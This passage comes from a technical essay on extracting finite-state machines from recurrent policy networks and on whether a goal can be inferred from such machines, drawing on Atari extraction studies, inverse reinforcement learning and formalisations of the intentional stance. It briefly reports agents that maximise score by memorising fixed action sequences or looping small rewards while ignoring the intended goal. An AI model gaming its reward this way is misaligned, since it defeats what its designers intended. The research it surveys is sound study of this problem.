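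The policy therefore needed only the information in the selected directions of the vector. The experiment does not by itself show that the policy moves between discrete states. Showing that would require swapping the selected part between runs in different machine states and correctly predicting each result from the machine's table.

### Which mappings should count?

The split into z and w is a choice of mapping, and the problem of the rock returns if any mapping is allowed. Distributed alignment search, a common method, uses gradient descent to find a rotation of the hidden space under which the swaps have the predicted effects. A rotation can mix units but cannot bend the space. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Sutter, Minder and colleagues asked what happens if the mapping can be any invertible function.

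They proved that any algorithm that solves a task then matches any network that solves it, under a few further assumptions. One of these is that every layer preserves all information about the input, so each layer plays the same role as Chalmers's record of past inputs. Their experiments used feedforward networks and transformers. With flexible non-linear mappings, they reached over 80% interchange intervention accuracy on a small network with random weights. On language models with random weights, they reached 100% for an algorithm that identifies which of two people in a sentence is receiving something. These models had learned nothing, so the match must have come from the mapping. With a linear mapping, accuracy was nearly perfect only in the fully trained model.

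The theorem does not cover a recurrent network whose hidden vectors merge as van Rossem and Saxe describe. If two strings lead to exactly the same vector, no mapping can recover the difference between them. The objection still applies to a network that never merges its vectors, such as one that fits its training data with a tree.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept that a network may implement an algorithm under a very contrived mapping, but they deny that this always explains much. A useful mapping should help predict what the network does on inputs that were not used to find it. For an extracted machine, one could learn the rotation from swaps between short strings and test it on longer ones. A mapping that merely fits the short-string swaps will probably fail on the longer strings.

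But allowing only rotations would be too strict. Geiger and colleagues point to small recurrent networks that Csordás and others trained in 2024 to repeat sequences of symbols. These networks store which symbol occurred in the direction of a vector, and its position in the vector's order of magnitude. The same symbol in two positions therefore lies along a single line, and no rotation can put the two positions into separate coordinates. If a swap fails under every rotation, the network may still store the state in a similar way.

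## What do machines extracted from game-playing networks look like?

In 2018, Koul and colleagues took networks trained to play Atari games and forced their memory into discrete states, rather than searching for such states, to see whether the networks still played well. Some of the machines they extracted were tiny, and one with three states played perfect Pong. Three years later, members of the same group re-examined such machines and found that minimisation, the last step of the method, made them misleading.

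### Quantised bottlenecks

The method uses autoencoders, networks that learn to compress a vector into a code and rebuild the vector from it. Here the code is quantised, so each number in it can only be −1, 0 or 1.

1. Train a recurrent network to play the game. The Atari networks had 32 recurrent units.
2. Run the network and record its hidden states, along with the features it computes from each screen. To cover more situations, Koul and colleagues made 30% of the moves random in part of each run.
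3. Train one autoencoder on the hidden states and another on the features.
4. Insert both into the network. The hidden state now passes through its autoencoder between one step and the next, and the features pass through theirs on the way to the recurrent layer.
5. If the score has dropped, fine-tune the altered network until its probabilities for each action match those of the original. Training it to copy only the chosen actions was less stable.
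6. Run the altered network and tabulate its transitions. Each hidden code that occurs becomes a state of a Moore machine, and each screen code becomes an input symbol.
7. Minimise the machine, and merge input symbols that always have the same effect.

Training ignores the rounding when computing gradients, much as Zeng and colleagues did in 1993. Before rounding, each number in the code goes through the function 1.5 tanh(x) − 0.5 tanh(3x), which is flat around x = 0 and so makes the value 0 easier to learn. A code of 64 numbers has about 3 × 10^30 possible values, but the altered Pong networks used fewer than 400.

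After step 4 the discrete codes drive the network's behaviour, because they are all it carries from one time step to the next. Machines extracted with k-means or L* only imitate the network, so their states may not drive its behaviour. But fine-tuning changes the network. The machine is probably a fair description of the original network if the score hardly depends on fine-tuning, but if the score depends on it heavily, the machine describes a new network that has learned to imitate the old one.

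Koul and colleagues first tried the method on three small tasks whose minimal machines they knew. In each task the agent had to name which of four hidden modes was active. One task required only the current observation, one required only counting, and one required both. They tested four code sizes on each task, and the method found the exact minimal machine in 11 of the 12 cases.

### Six Atari games

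The ranges in this table cover four combinations of code sizes.

| Game | Network's score | Score after insertion | Score after fine-tuning | States before minimising | States after | Input symbols after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 20 | 21 | 373–383 | 3–4 | 10–12 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | not needed | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | not needed | 26–49 | 24–33 | 1 |
| Boxing | 100 | 94–98 | 97–100 | 1,173–2,621 | 13–14 | 79–119 |
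| Breakout | 773 | 25–85 | 377–423 | 1,583–1,898 | 8–11 | 27–30 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 365–520 | 1,040–1,430 | 1,495–1,931 | 6–12 | 27–35 |

The three-state Pong machine has one state for each action. A given input symbol always leads to the same state, whatever state the machine was in before, so the latest screen alone determines the move and the machine needs no memory.

The Freeway and Bowling machines have a single input symbol, so nothing on the screen can affect what they do. In Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a busy road, the machine moves up at every step. In Bowling, it goes through an opening series of actions and then repeats a loop. Koul and colleagues point out that this is hard to notice by watching the network play.

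The Breakout machines lost almost half the network's score or more. After clearing the first board, the player has to press the fire button to continue, but the altered network never did and waited until time ran out. The autoencoders had reproduced such rare moments badly, and a single missing button press would barely change a fidelity measure averaged over all steps.

### Why a fixed sequence can win

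The Atari console had no source of random numbers, as Machado, Bellemare and colleagues explain in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017). The standard software for Atari research was also deterministic, so every game started in the same state and the same actions always led to the same result. A player could therefore get a high score by memorising one good sequence of actions. Koul and colleagues used deterministic games.

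A search program can find such sequences without learning anything about the game. *Frog Soup* (2025) describes one for Frogger that copies the game at every frame and tries each of the five actions. The search needed at least 1,320 more simulation steps to raise the score to 9, and it ran out of memory trying to reach 10.

Machado and colleagues recommend "sticky actions" to expose memorised sequences. *First return, then explore* (2020) describes the rule as a 25% chance, at each step, that the game repeats the player's previous action instead of taking the new one. If a fixed sequence switches actions 20 times, the chance that every switch happens on time is 0.75^20, or about 0.3%. Some delays will be harmless, but after a harmful one the ball or the paddle is in the wrong place and the sequence continues unchanged. *Frog Soup* notes that even a little such randomness drastically reduces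 the performance of memorised sequences.

The Freeway machine would pass this test because it always moves up. Repeating its previous action would change nothing, so it would still score 21. A test would have to change the traffic to show that the machine ignores it.

### What minimisation hides

Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2021), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, used the same extraction method but studied the machines before minimisation. They looked for decision points, which are states where the next state depends on the observation. One of their Pong machines had 383 states and no decision points, so it was a fixed sequence, like the Bowling machine of 2018. Minimisation turned it into a machine with three states and 12 input symbols, in which every state was a decision point.

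A shorter sequence shows how this happens. Suppose a machine moves up, receives screen p, moves down, receives q, moves down again, receives r, and moves up. Before minimisation it has four states in sequence, each with at most one entry in its row of the transition table. The two "up" states have no entries in the same column, so they can merge, and so can the two "down" states. In the resulting two-state machine, "down" leads back to itself on q and to "up" on r. Screen r now appears to trigger the upward move, although in the original machine that move was just the fourth in the sequence.

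The network's play in Pong can therefore look like a set of reflexes or a fixed sequence, depending on how one fills in the blanks. The 383-state machine had 369 different screen codes, so almost every step had its own code. In a game that always runs the same way, the screen and the time carry nearly the same information, so recorded play can't show which one the network relied on. To find out, one would have to show the network a familiar screen at the wrong time.

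The same thing happened in Boxing. One machine had 1,274 states and no decision points, but all 19 states of its minimal version were decision points. Koul and colleagues had concluded from the transitions of their own minimised Boxing machines that the network used both memory and the screen, but minimisation may have produced that appearance.

Danesh and colleagues object to minimisation mainly because it merges states with different meanings. In Ms. Pac-Man, a single state of the minimal machine covered moments early in the game, when most rewards remained, and moments near the end, when few were left. It also covered moments both with and without a ghost nearby. Minimisation only requires that the merged machine still give the same outputs on the recorded transitions.

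The T-maze machine shows the same effect on a small scale when Start merges with Left remembered. The merged state, which means "no cue yet, or the cue was left", loops back to itself on a and c, leads to Right remembered on b, and leads to a left turn on j. This machine appears to turn left by default and to need to remember only the right cue, whereas the five-state machine appears to remember either cue. If a network stores the two cues in separate regions, the smaller machine does not show this.

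Milani, Topin and colleagues raise a related objection in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They argue that minimisation changes the agent, but researchers still treat the result as equivalent to the original. The agent acts like the machine without working that way internally. The objection is right about the minimal machines, whose states no longer correspond to single codes in the network. It is less convincing for the machines before minimisation, at least in Pong, Freeway and Bowling, where the discrete codes carried the network's memory and inserting them changed the score by at most one point. In Breakout the objection applies even before minimisation, because inserting the codes reduced the score from 773 to between 25 and 85, and fine-tuning had to recover the rest.

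### Which decisions matter?

To make large machines readable, Danesh and colleagues drew every stretch without a decision as a single arrow. A Bowling machine with 630 states had only five decision points. A Pong machine had one important decision point, at the start of each rally, where it entered one of three loops. The screens that led to different loops were almost identical, but the ball started in a slightly different place in odd and even rounds, and this was enough to change the loop.

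To test whether such decisions mattered, they removed branches one at a time, starting with the least used. Whenever the machine would have taken a removed branch, they sent it down the most used one instead. They kept each removal only if the score stayed within a set tolerance.

They tested two machines for each of seven Atari games, and after this pruning none of the 14 had any decision points left. No score fell, and one Ms. Pac-Man score rose from 3,060 to 3,080. Networks trained with R2D2, a newer learning algorithm, scored much higher in four of the games, including about 10,000 in Ms. Pac-Man. The machines extracted from these networks could also be pruned to fixed sequences.

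Pruning shows that a player doesn't need the screen to get these scores, but the network may still have used it. Most of the unpruned machines did respond to the screen. Danesh and colleagues compare this to a driver who chooses between two equally good routes by checking whether the temperature is an even number, so the temperature affects the route but not how good the trip is.

Results differed for control tasks with random starting conditions. In CartPole, where the player keeps a pole upright by pushing a cart left or right, the pruned machine kept two decision points and still got the full score of 500. It pushed left until the pole's velocity passed a threshold, then pushed right until velocity and angle triggered a switch. In a lunar landing task, pruning removed only 11 of one machine's 195 decision points. A machine for the T-maze would also keep its decision point, because the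 cue is random.

Machines extracted from networks that played Atari games with added randomness were hard to read. Different plays of the same game went through mostly different states. Danesh and colleagues suggest that the extraction method may be inadequate for such games, or that the networks may store many fixed sequences and follow whichever is closest to the current situation. Their experiments don't show which explanation is right.

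### Machines from less predictable tasks

In *A²*, Lu and Liu (2019) applied the bottleneck method to a network that holds an underwater platform in place. Every episode had random currents that could overpower the platform's thrusters, and the network couldn't observe the currents' forces directly. The full machine was too large to interpret, so they kept only the states common to many episodes. In about 70% of test episodes, the network cycled among these states in time with the current, and each state stood for thrust at or near its limit. A fixed sequence could not have kept time with the current, because the current differed between episodes.

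The most recent work uses extraction to produce policies that people can check. In *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) train a recurrent network on a POMDP, then train a second network to imitate its actions using a number of memory states they fix in advance. They criticise the three-valued codes of 2018 because the number of possible states grows exponentially with the length of the code.

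In most of the seven test problems, a controller with three memory states performed almost as well as the original network. In an evasion problem with 314,000 situations, the network's probability of success was about 0.85, estimated from 512 simulated runs, and the three-state controller's was 0.84. The controller's figure is exact because a finite controller and a finite POMDP together form a finite Markov chain, which standard software can analyse.

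These three-state controllers are more complex than the three-state Pong machine because their action depends on the current observation as well as the state. The evasion problem has about 158,000 observations, so the full table could have up to 474,000 entries. The scores measure how well the controllers perform, not how closely they match the network's behavior. On harder tasks, where one controller had to work in thousands of variants of a problem, the controller fell further behind the network as the network improved. The gap disappeared when Hudák and colleagues let the imitating network keep a continuous memory, so the limit on memory states had caused it.

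In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) extracted machines from small recurrent controllers that move over a grid, reading and writing symbols as a Turing machine does. The controllers learned by imitating an expert program's visible actions, without access to its internal states. One extraction method links hidden vectors that are less than a distance ε apart and treats each connected group as a state. If the groups contradict each other, it halves ε and starts again.

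Papazov and colleagues proved that eight extracted machines carry out the intended procedure (addition, multiplication or the simulation of arbitrary Turing machines) on inputs of any length. The proofs extend to the networks only if the networks' hidden states keep following the extracted machines on longer runs. The evidence for this assumption is good but comes from a finite number of runs. In one case, the extracted machine stopped changing after 23 recorded runs.

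They also constructed machines that match the expert on every possible training input but stop too early on longer ones. The false machine for binary addition has 14 states, while the expert has 11. Several of the trained networks had enough capacity to represent such false solutions, but most of them learned to add 5,000-digit numbers after training on numbers of at most three digits. Gradient descent therefore seems to favour the general procedure in these tasks, though the training data did not require it.

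### What a high score says about goals

The Freeway machine scores 21 without any representation of the chicken, the cars or the far side of the road. DQN, an earlier Atari-playing network, averaged 30.3, so the machine's apparent goal is better described as pressing "up" than as crossing as often as possible. The Bowling machine can't respond to the pins that are still standing. Both machines came from training that rewarded points, so such training can produce a machine that scores well without checking whether it is getting closer to a goal.

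The score may also be a poor guide to the goal people have in mind. Machado and colleagues note that in some games an agent can maximise its score by collecting small rewards in a loop while ignoring what human players would consider the main goal.

But a fixed sequence doesn't prove that the agent has no goal. In a deterministic game, an agent could plan every move at the start and then carry out the plan without looking at the screen. The machine extracted from it would look just like the Bowling machine, so evidence of planning has to come from something other than the extracted machine.

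A high score is stronger evidence about a network when the task includes chance events, though it is mainly evidence about the network's memory. In *When Does Reward Teach State?*, Allchin (2026) trained recurrent networks to steer a hidden automaton into an accepting state. The network chose about half of the input symbols and the rest were random, so no memorised sequence could work reliably. A probe then tested whether the automaton's current state could be read from the network.

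On a task that required tracking a binary number's remainder when divided by 3, the best training method reached 96% of the highest possible success rate, and the probe could read the state almost as well as it could in networks trained directly to predict the state. On parity, a weaker training method did no better than random play, and the probe did not find the state. The probe also failed on 86 of 103 automata that, like parity, have no symbol that leads two different states to the same one. In most of these failures the network earned a low reward, but in a few it earned a high reward even though the probe could not read the state.

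## Does a state machine determine which goal it serves?

Suppose the extracted T-maze machine has no blanks left in its table and agrees with its network on all possible inputs, and that swapping hidden states has confirmed that the network uses the machine's states. An observer then knows what the network would do after any sequence of inputs, but many goals, some of them absurd, still fit the machine equally well. How many fit depends on what else the observer assumes about the machine's environment, beliefs and competence.

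### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) studied this problem for people in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. Inverse reinforcement learning is meant to infer what people want from what they do, but people make mistakes, so Armstrong and Mindermann split a policy into two parts. A reward function R gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1. A planner p turns reward functions into policies, so it describes how well or badly someone pursues a given reward. The pair (p, R) is compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π.

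Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function, some planner produces π from that reward function. The one-line proof uses the planner that produces π whatever the reward is. An observer who knows nothing about the planner therefore can't use the policy to rule out any reward function. More observation doesn't help, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows the whole policy.

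A situation can include everything that has happened so far, so the theorem also covers tasks that need memory. In the T-maze, the machine's state can stand for the history, since it alone determines the action. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three degenerate pairs that exist for any policy. In the state Turn left, they look like this:

| Planner | Reward for turning left | Reward for any other action | Why the machine turns left |
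|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: follows the table whatever the reward | 0 | 0 | The table requires it |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 | 0 | 1 is the highest |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 | 0 | −1 is the lowest |

The other four states follow the same pattern, with "forward" or "turn right" as the special action. All three pairs reproduce the machine exactly. The first attributes no goal to it, the second attributes the goal of doing whatever it does, and the third attributes the goal of doing anything else, which it fails to achieve at every step.

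Reversing the signs of both parts works for sensible pairs too. The T-maze machine could be seeking treasure competently, or it could have the goal of avoiding treasure and always choose the worst plan for doing so. Someone who wanted to help the machine would lead it to the treasure in the first case and keep it away in the second.

### Why simplicity does not settle the matter

The obvious response is to prefer the simplest pair. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. They show that the degenerate pairs do well by this measure:

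1. Given any compatible pair, a program can produce the policy by applying the planner to the reward. This adds little to its length.
2. Given the policy, a few more short steps produce each degenerate pair. For the greedy one, the program only has to define a reward of 1 for the policy's own action and 0 for the rest.
3. The degenerate pairs are therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest compatible pair, however short that is.

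This holds even if the shortest description of a policy is "search for the move that does best under this reward". The indifferent planner can contain that whole program while the official reward stays at zero.

The argument depends on the programming language, because one could design a language in which the sensible pair has a program one symbol long. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a language in which steps such as "apply the planner" and "reverse the sign" are short. In such a language, simplicity also can't distinguish a sensible pair from the same pair with both signs reversed.

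The proof shows only that the degenerate pairs are nearly as short as the shortest pair, so the sensible pair might still be the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that this is unlikely for human behaviour, because a sensible pair has to specify which of a person's actions are mistakes and how bad each one is, and people disagree about that.

Similarly, any history of the universe fits an empty starting state plus laws that list every event, but few physicists would give up on simple laws for that reason. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because predicting behaviour takes only the policy, while finding the goal requires separating the planner from the reward. Simplicity probably wouldn't help identify the T-maze machine's goal anyway, since its table has five rows, while describing it as a treasure seeker takes a planner, a reward and a model of the maze.

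Other measures of simplicity have the same problem. Counting running time doesn't rule out the indifferent planner, which runs as fast as the policy. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward fails because each degenerate pair has one trivial part. Requiring the two parts to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but mixtures of them could still meet the requirement, such as an indifferent planner for some states and a greedy one for the others.

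A program can reveal more about an agent's goal than its policy does. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice calls in a poker game against Bob. One program for Alice estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. Another estimates her chance from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. The first Alice seems to want the money, and the second seems to want Bob to win. This reasoning works only if the program's variables mean what their names suggest. A minimal machine provides even less evidence, because all programs with the same behaviour have the same minimal machine, and the observer supplies names like "Left remembered".

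### Every deterministic machine is the best at something

To take the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance is to predict a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) give a mathematical version of this idea in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*. They assume perfect rationality, which excludes the anti-greedy planner, but they let the observer choose the system's beliefs as well as its goal.

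The observer describes the system's beliefs and goal with one imagined environment, which receives the system's actions, sends it inputs and sometimes produces a success signal that the system can't see. The system's goal is to maximize the chance of at least one success. The observer may attribute this environment to the system if no other policy has a better chance of success there. The imagined environment doesn't have to resemble the real one, since it represents what the system supposedly believes.

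Every system's policy is optimal in some environment of this kind. For instance, if success is impossible, every policy is optimal because none has any chance of succeeding. A stricter requirement is that the system's policy be the only optimal one. McGregor and colleagues find that all deterministic policies can meet this requirement and no others can.

*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), by the same authors, gives the proof, which constructs an environment for any deterministic policy. For the T-maze machine, this environment would send one of the four inputs a, b, c and j at random at each step. Success has probability 3/4 at every step as long as all earlier actions followed the machine's table. After the first departure, success never occurs again.

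The T-maze machine eventually succeeds with probability 1. Suppose another machine is identical except that, if the first two inputs are a and then j, its third action is to turn right instead of left. Those inputs occur in that order with probability 1/16, and three steps pass without success with probability 1/64. The altered machine therefore fails with probability 1/1024. Any other difference also leaves some chance of failure, so the original machine is the only optimum.

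A policy that makes random choices can't be the only optimal policy, because its chance of success is an average over the deterministic policies it mixes, and at least one of those must do as well as the average.

Every DFA can therefore be the unique optimum for some combination of goal and beliefs. That includes the "no 000" machine, a machine that accepts everything, and the one-state Freeway machine that always moves up. Being optimal for some goal doesn't distinguish one DFA's behaviour from another's. McGregor and colleagues call their result a kind of no-go theorem because it challenges attempts to detect agents by their behaviour alone. An extracted machine may even be deterministic only because of the extraction, since Koul and colleagues' Atari networks gave each action a probability.

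The T-maze machine fits the ordinary goal of reaching the treasure, but other machines fit that goal too. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* proves that an environment can single out a policy only if every input stays possible at each step while the system follows that policy. A second cue never appears in the real maze, so the ordinary goal doesn't determine how to fill the blanks in the table, while the contrived goal determines every entry.

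McGregor and colleagues suspect that a contrived goal of this kind will rarely, if ever, be a useful explanation of a real system. Their theory can't rank the possible explanations, but they suggest that limits on memory or computation might provide a way to do so. Such limits do change the result. In their version of a classic puzzle, a driver with no memory passes endless identical exits and wants to turn off at the second. A driver who always turns or never turns can't succeed. One who turns with probability 1/2 at each exit succeeds a quarter of the time, which is better than any other policy without memory.

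### Beliefs that follow Bayes' rule

So far the internal states have mattered only because they determine outputs. *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021) proposes mapping each state to a belief and requiring the beliefs to change consistently as inputs arrive. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) adds actions and goals, which gives a test that applies to Moore machines.

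To apply the test, an observer proposes a POMDP and a map ψ, where ψ(h|m) is the probability of hidden situation h that the observer interprets machine state m as representing. The machine's output in state m is ω(m), and κ(h′, i | h, a) is the probability that action a in situation h leads to situation h′ and input i. The machine passes if it meets two conditions.

- **Beliefs.** If input i takes the machine from m to m′, the new belief must be the one that Bayes' rule gives:

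 ψ(h′|m′) = Σ_h κ(h′, i | h, ω(m)) ψ(h|m) / Σ_{h,h″} κ(h″, i | h, ω(m)) ψ(h|m).

- **Actions.** The output ω(m) must be optimal for the belief ψ(m), given the POMDP's rewards and discounting.

Inputs that have probability zero in the POMDP place no constraint on the machine. The machine never receives the rewards, and the POMDP doesn't have to match the real environment, because the test requires the beliefs to be consistent but not necessarily correct.

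The T-maze machine fails this test for the actual maze. Suppose Start means being at the foot of a corridor of length 50, with the treasure equally likely to be on either side. After the cue a and one step, Bayes' rule makes both the side and the position certain. The input c then moves the believed position one step forward, but the machine stays in Left remembered, and each state can have only one belief.

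The machine passes the test for a slightly different maze, in which the corridor ends with the same probability at every step. There, the state Left remembered can be interpreted as the belief "in the corridor, treasure on the left", which stays correct after any number of c's. The input j changes this belief to "at the junction, treasure on the left", for which turning left is optimal. The table must also send the machine back to Start after a turn so that a new walk can begin. Under this test, the machine therefore has a false belief about the corridor.

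Lambrechts and colleagues' networks might do better in the real maze, because their hidden states carried nearly all the information about position that minimisation discards. But Biehl and Virgo require exact Bayesian updates, and a trained network's updates are probably only approximate.

To prove that machines of this kind exist, Biehl and Virgo built one from a POMDP that Edward Sondik had analysed in 1978. The POMDP has two hidden situations, two actions and two inputs. The machine's state is a number m between 0 and 1, which stands for the probability of the first situation. At m = 0 the machine is certain of the second situation. Its action then makes the two situations equally likely at the next step. Input 1 has a probability of 1/5 in the first situation and 3/5 in the second, so after receiving it the machine should believe in the first situation with probability

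(1/2 × 1/5) / (1/2 × 1/5 + 1/2 × 3/5) = 1/4.

The machine's update formula takes it from 0 to 0.25. Biehl and Virgo rely on Sondik's solution for the condition on actions. In that solution, the action changes when m crosses 0.1188. The machine has infinitely many possible states, so it is not a finite automaton.

### A trivial reading that always passes

Any deterministic Moore machine passes Biehl and Virgo's test if the observer may choose the POMDP freely. For the T-maze machine, with its table completed, the following choice works:

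- The hidden situations are the machine's own five states.
- Each of the four inputs arrives with probability 1/4, whatever the action. The hidden situation then changes exactly as the machine's table prescribes.
- In state m, the machine is certain that the hidden situation is m.
- The reward is 1 if the action is the machine's own output for that situation and 0 otherwise.

To check the beliefs, consider the case where the machine is in Left remembered and receives j. The only situation that can follow is Turn left. The joint probability of Turn left and j is 1/4, and the total probability of j is also 1/4, so Bayes' rule gives Turn left a probability of 1. This matches the state the machine moves to. The same calculation works for every other entry in the table.

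The actions are also optimal. They don't affect later inputs or situations, so the best action is always the one with the highest immediate reward, which is the machine's own output. The same argument holds for other numbers of states and inputs. A deterministic recurrent network that reads a finite alphabet also passes, with its hidden vectors as the hidden situations.

This reading reintroduces the greedy planner's reward, along with beliefs that match it. It is therefore trivially true that some POMDP fits any given deterministic machine. A particular POMDP may still fail to fit, as the corridor of length 50 shows.

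### Narrowing the choice

The trivial POMDP rewards the machine's outputs themselves, and those outputs have no effect on the environment. An observer could rule out both features by requiring goals to concern outcomes in the world and by fixing the environment in advance.

*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) addresses a closely related question. It takes a Moore machine and its environment as given and expresses the goal as a "good set" of acceptable situations. For a thermostat, these might be all situations in which the room is between 19 °C and 25 °C. The machine is a good regulator if the good set contains a non-empty set of joint states of machine and environment that the two never leave once they are in it.

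In the T-maze, the good set could be every situation except being in the wrong arm. The machine never enters that arm if it starts at the foot of the maze in Start. Avoiding the treasure would also count as a goal under the bare definition, because a machine that began the walk with the wrong side in memory would avoid it forever. Requiring the good set to include the normal start of the maze rules this out.

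Many good sets are still possible. The machine also keeps the walker inside the maze, and an observer could define a good set containing exactly the situations the machine brings about. That goal concerns outcomes, but the observer has still derived it from the behaviour. Virgo and colleagues accept that the observer chooses the good set and that another observer might choose differently.

They also prove that an observer can attribute beliefs about the environment to any good regulator. Each belief is a set of possible situations, without probabilities. The state "left remembered" can then stand for every position in the corridor with the treasure on the left, which solves the problem with the corridor of length 50. The beliefs can also be trivial, since a machine with one state, like the one for Freeway, can only ever have one belief.

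Inverse reinforcement learning normally fixes the environment, as McGregor and colleagues point out, but this doesn't by itself rule out a reward for the machine's own actions. Suppose the maze is fixed, rewards depend only on which arm the walker enters and where the treasure is, and the machine is optimal. Then the reward for entering the treasure arm must be at least as high as the reward for entering the other, which rules out a goal of avoiding treasure. But the machine is also optimal if both arms give the same reward, or if neither gives any.

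Inferring a goal from a machine's behaviour depends much on the assumption that the machine acts optimally. Many methods use a weaker assumption, that better actions are exponentially more likely but mistakes still occur. Armstrong and Mindermann object that people's mistakes are systematic, not random, so a repeated mistake looks like a preference. Training on a reward does push networks towards high scores, which gives the assumption of optimality some support. It can still mislead, because the Breakout machines that never pressed the fire button after clearing the first board would appear to prefer waiting.

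A last option is to observe the system in several environments. Amin and Singh showed in 2016 that this can resolve much of the ambiguity if the environments cover all possible dynamics and the system is optimal in each one. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that it doesn't help when the planner is unknown.

If a machine's full table is known, a new maze with the same inputs reveals no new behaviour, but one goal now has to explain what the machine does in both mazes. Suppose a second maze reverses the cues, so that the cue a means the treasure is on the right. The T-maze machine still turns left after a and misses the treasure. The goal of going to the side the cue used to indicate explains both results, while the goal of reaching the treasure explains only the first. An observer can still say the machine seeks the treasure by assuming it falsely believes the cues have kept their old meaning.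 Rejecting that explanation requires evidence or assumptions about the machine's beliefs.

### Inferring a reward from a recurrent network

*Inferring the function performed by a recurrent neural network* (Chalk, Tkačik and Marre, 2021) applies inverse reinforcement learning to simulated recurrent networks whose neurons either spike or stay silent. It treats each neuron as an agent that decides whether to spike. All the neurons share one reward, which depends on the activity of the whole network and on its external input.

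The neurons maximise the average reward minus λ times a coding cost. This cost measures how much information each neuron's activity carries about the other neurons and the input, so it pushes the neurons towards responses that don't depend on either. An optimal neuron is therefore more likely, but not certain, to enter the better states, and how much more likely it is shows how much better they are. With the planner fixed, the reward is generally unique, apart from its scale and an added constant.

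If there is no external input, the reward for a pattern of activity σ has an exact formula:

r(σ) = nλ Σ_i log [ p(σ_i | σ_/i) / p(σ_i) ] + C.

Here n is the number of neurons, σ_i is the activity of neuron i, σ_/i is the activity of all the others, and C is any constant. The reward is high when each neuron's activity is more likely given the others than it is on its own.

Suppose a network has two neurons. At each step, one of them, picked at random, copies the other with probability 0.8 and does the opposite otherwise. Each spikes half the time. With λ = 1 and C = 0, the formula gives 4 log(0.8/0.5), or about 1.9, when they agree, and 4 log(0.2/0.5), or about −3.7, when they disagree. The inferred preference for agreement is the same whether an optimiser produced the copying or someone wired it in. Using the formula means assuming that the network was optimised for something, so the result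 can't show whether it was.

When that assumption holds, the method works well on small networks. Chalk and colleagues optimised eight neurons to fire exactly two spikes for one input and exactly six for the other. This goal was hard to guess from the neurons' responses, but the inferred rewards fell into two groups, and only the states with the right number of spikes for the input were in the higher group. Chalk and colleagues then used the inferred reward to predict how the remaining neurons should respond after the loss of a cell, or how the network should respond after one input became rarer. The predictions improved with more data.

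Inferring the reward requires many assumptions. The network's next state must depend only on its current state and input, and the coding cost must be the only constraint on the neurons. Each neuron must be optimised with full knowledge of how the rest of the network behaves. The network must be exactly optimal for the unknown reward, and Chalk and colleagues warn that the results could mislead if it is only approximately optimal. To predict what happens after a change, they also assume that the network adapts to keep performing the same function. They built their test networks to meet these conditions, but a network trained on the T-maze by ordinary methods probably would not meet them. Even if it did, the inferred reward would be for patterns of activity in the network, and someone would still have to connect those patterns with treasure or cues.

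Larger networks need further assumptions, since the number of possible states doubles with each neuron. For twelve neurons in a ring, Chalk and colleagues approximated the value of each state with a simpler function. With this approximation, many rewards fitted the same activity. The true reward was 1 when exactly four adjacent neurons were active and 0 otherwise. Chalk and colleagues tried three assumptions about its form: that few states are rewarded, that the reward depends on pairs of neurons, and that it depends only on how many neurons are active. All three fitted the true reward reasonably well over the states the network visited. When the researchers raised the coding cost and optimised the network again, only the first two assumptions predicted its new activity.

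## When does a goal predict behaviour well enough to be credited?

Many goals fit the T-maze machine, so fit alone is no reason to credit it with any of them. For Dennett, the reason to credit a system with a goal is that doing so helps predict its behaviour. An observer can predict a system from its physical make-up, which he calls the physical stance, or take the intentional stance and treat it as a rational agent. Biehl and Virgo understand him as recommending the intentional stance wherever it predicts better. McGregor and colleagues leave this comparison between the stances out of their theory.

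A goal may also be useful because it gives a simpler way to predict behaviour. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of Dennett's examples. Newton's laws directly predict the parabolic path of a falling stone, while saying that the stone wants to reach the ground wouldn't explain that shape. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when it is too cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. The third example is a game-playing computer, represented in the paper by the policy network of the Go program AlphaGo, which picks moves without searching ahead. A description of the network by its weights is very long, while "it wants to win at Go" is short.

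The T-maze machine's table already predicts every move, so crediting the machine with a goal could only make prediction simpler, not more accurate. If an observer already has a map of the maze and knows how to plan a route, "it seeks the treasure" is a very short description, but so is "it turns to the cued side". A list of the weights of the network behind the machine is far longer than either sentence, so someone who had only the weights would gain a lot from the intentional stance. Extraction removes most of that gain by supplying a mechanical description as short as the goal.

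Crediting a controller with a goal can still be useful when the extracted machine is large. Hudák and colleagues' controller for the evasion problem may need a huge table, while its goal fits in one sentence. But the goal predicts a particular move only where one move is clearly best and the controller finds it.

*Why We Care About Understanding* (2026), citing Dennett among others, says that a string has a pattern if and only if it has a description shorter than itself. Suppose the T-maze machine walks the maze 1,000 times. A list of its turns takes 1,000 bits, but anyone who knows the cues can replace the list with one line that states either the goal or the rule. The turns therefore have a pattern, but the pattern isn't evidence for the goal over the rule.

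### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) quantifies Dennett's idea with maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which measures how much better a goal predicts a system's choices than random guessing does.

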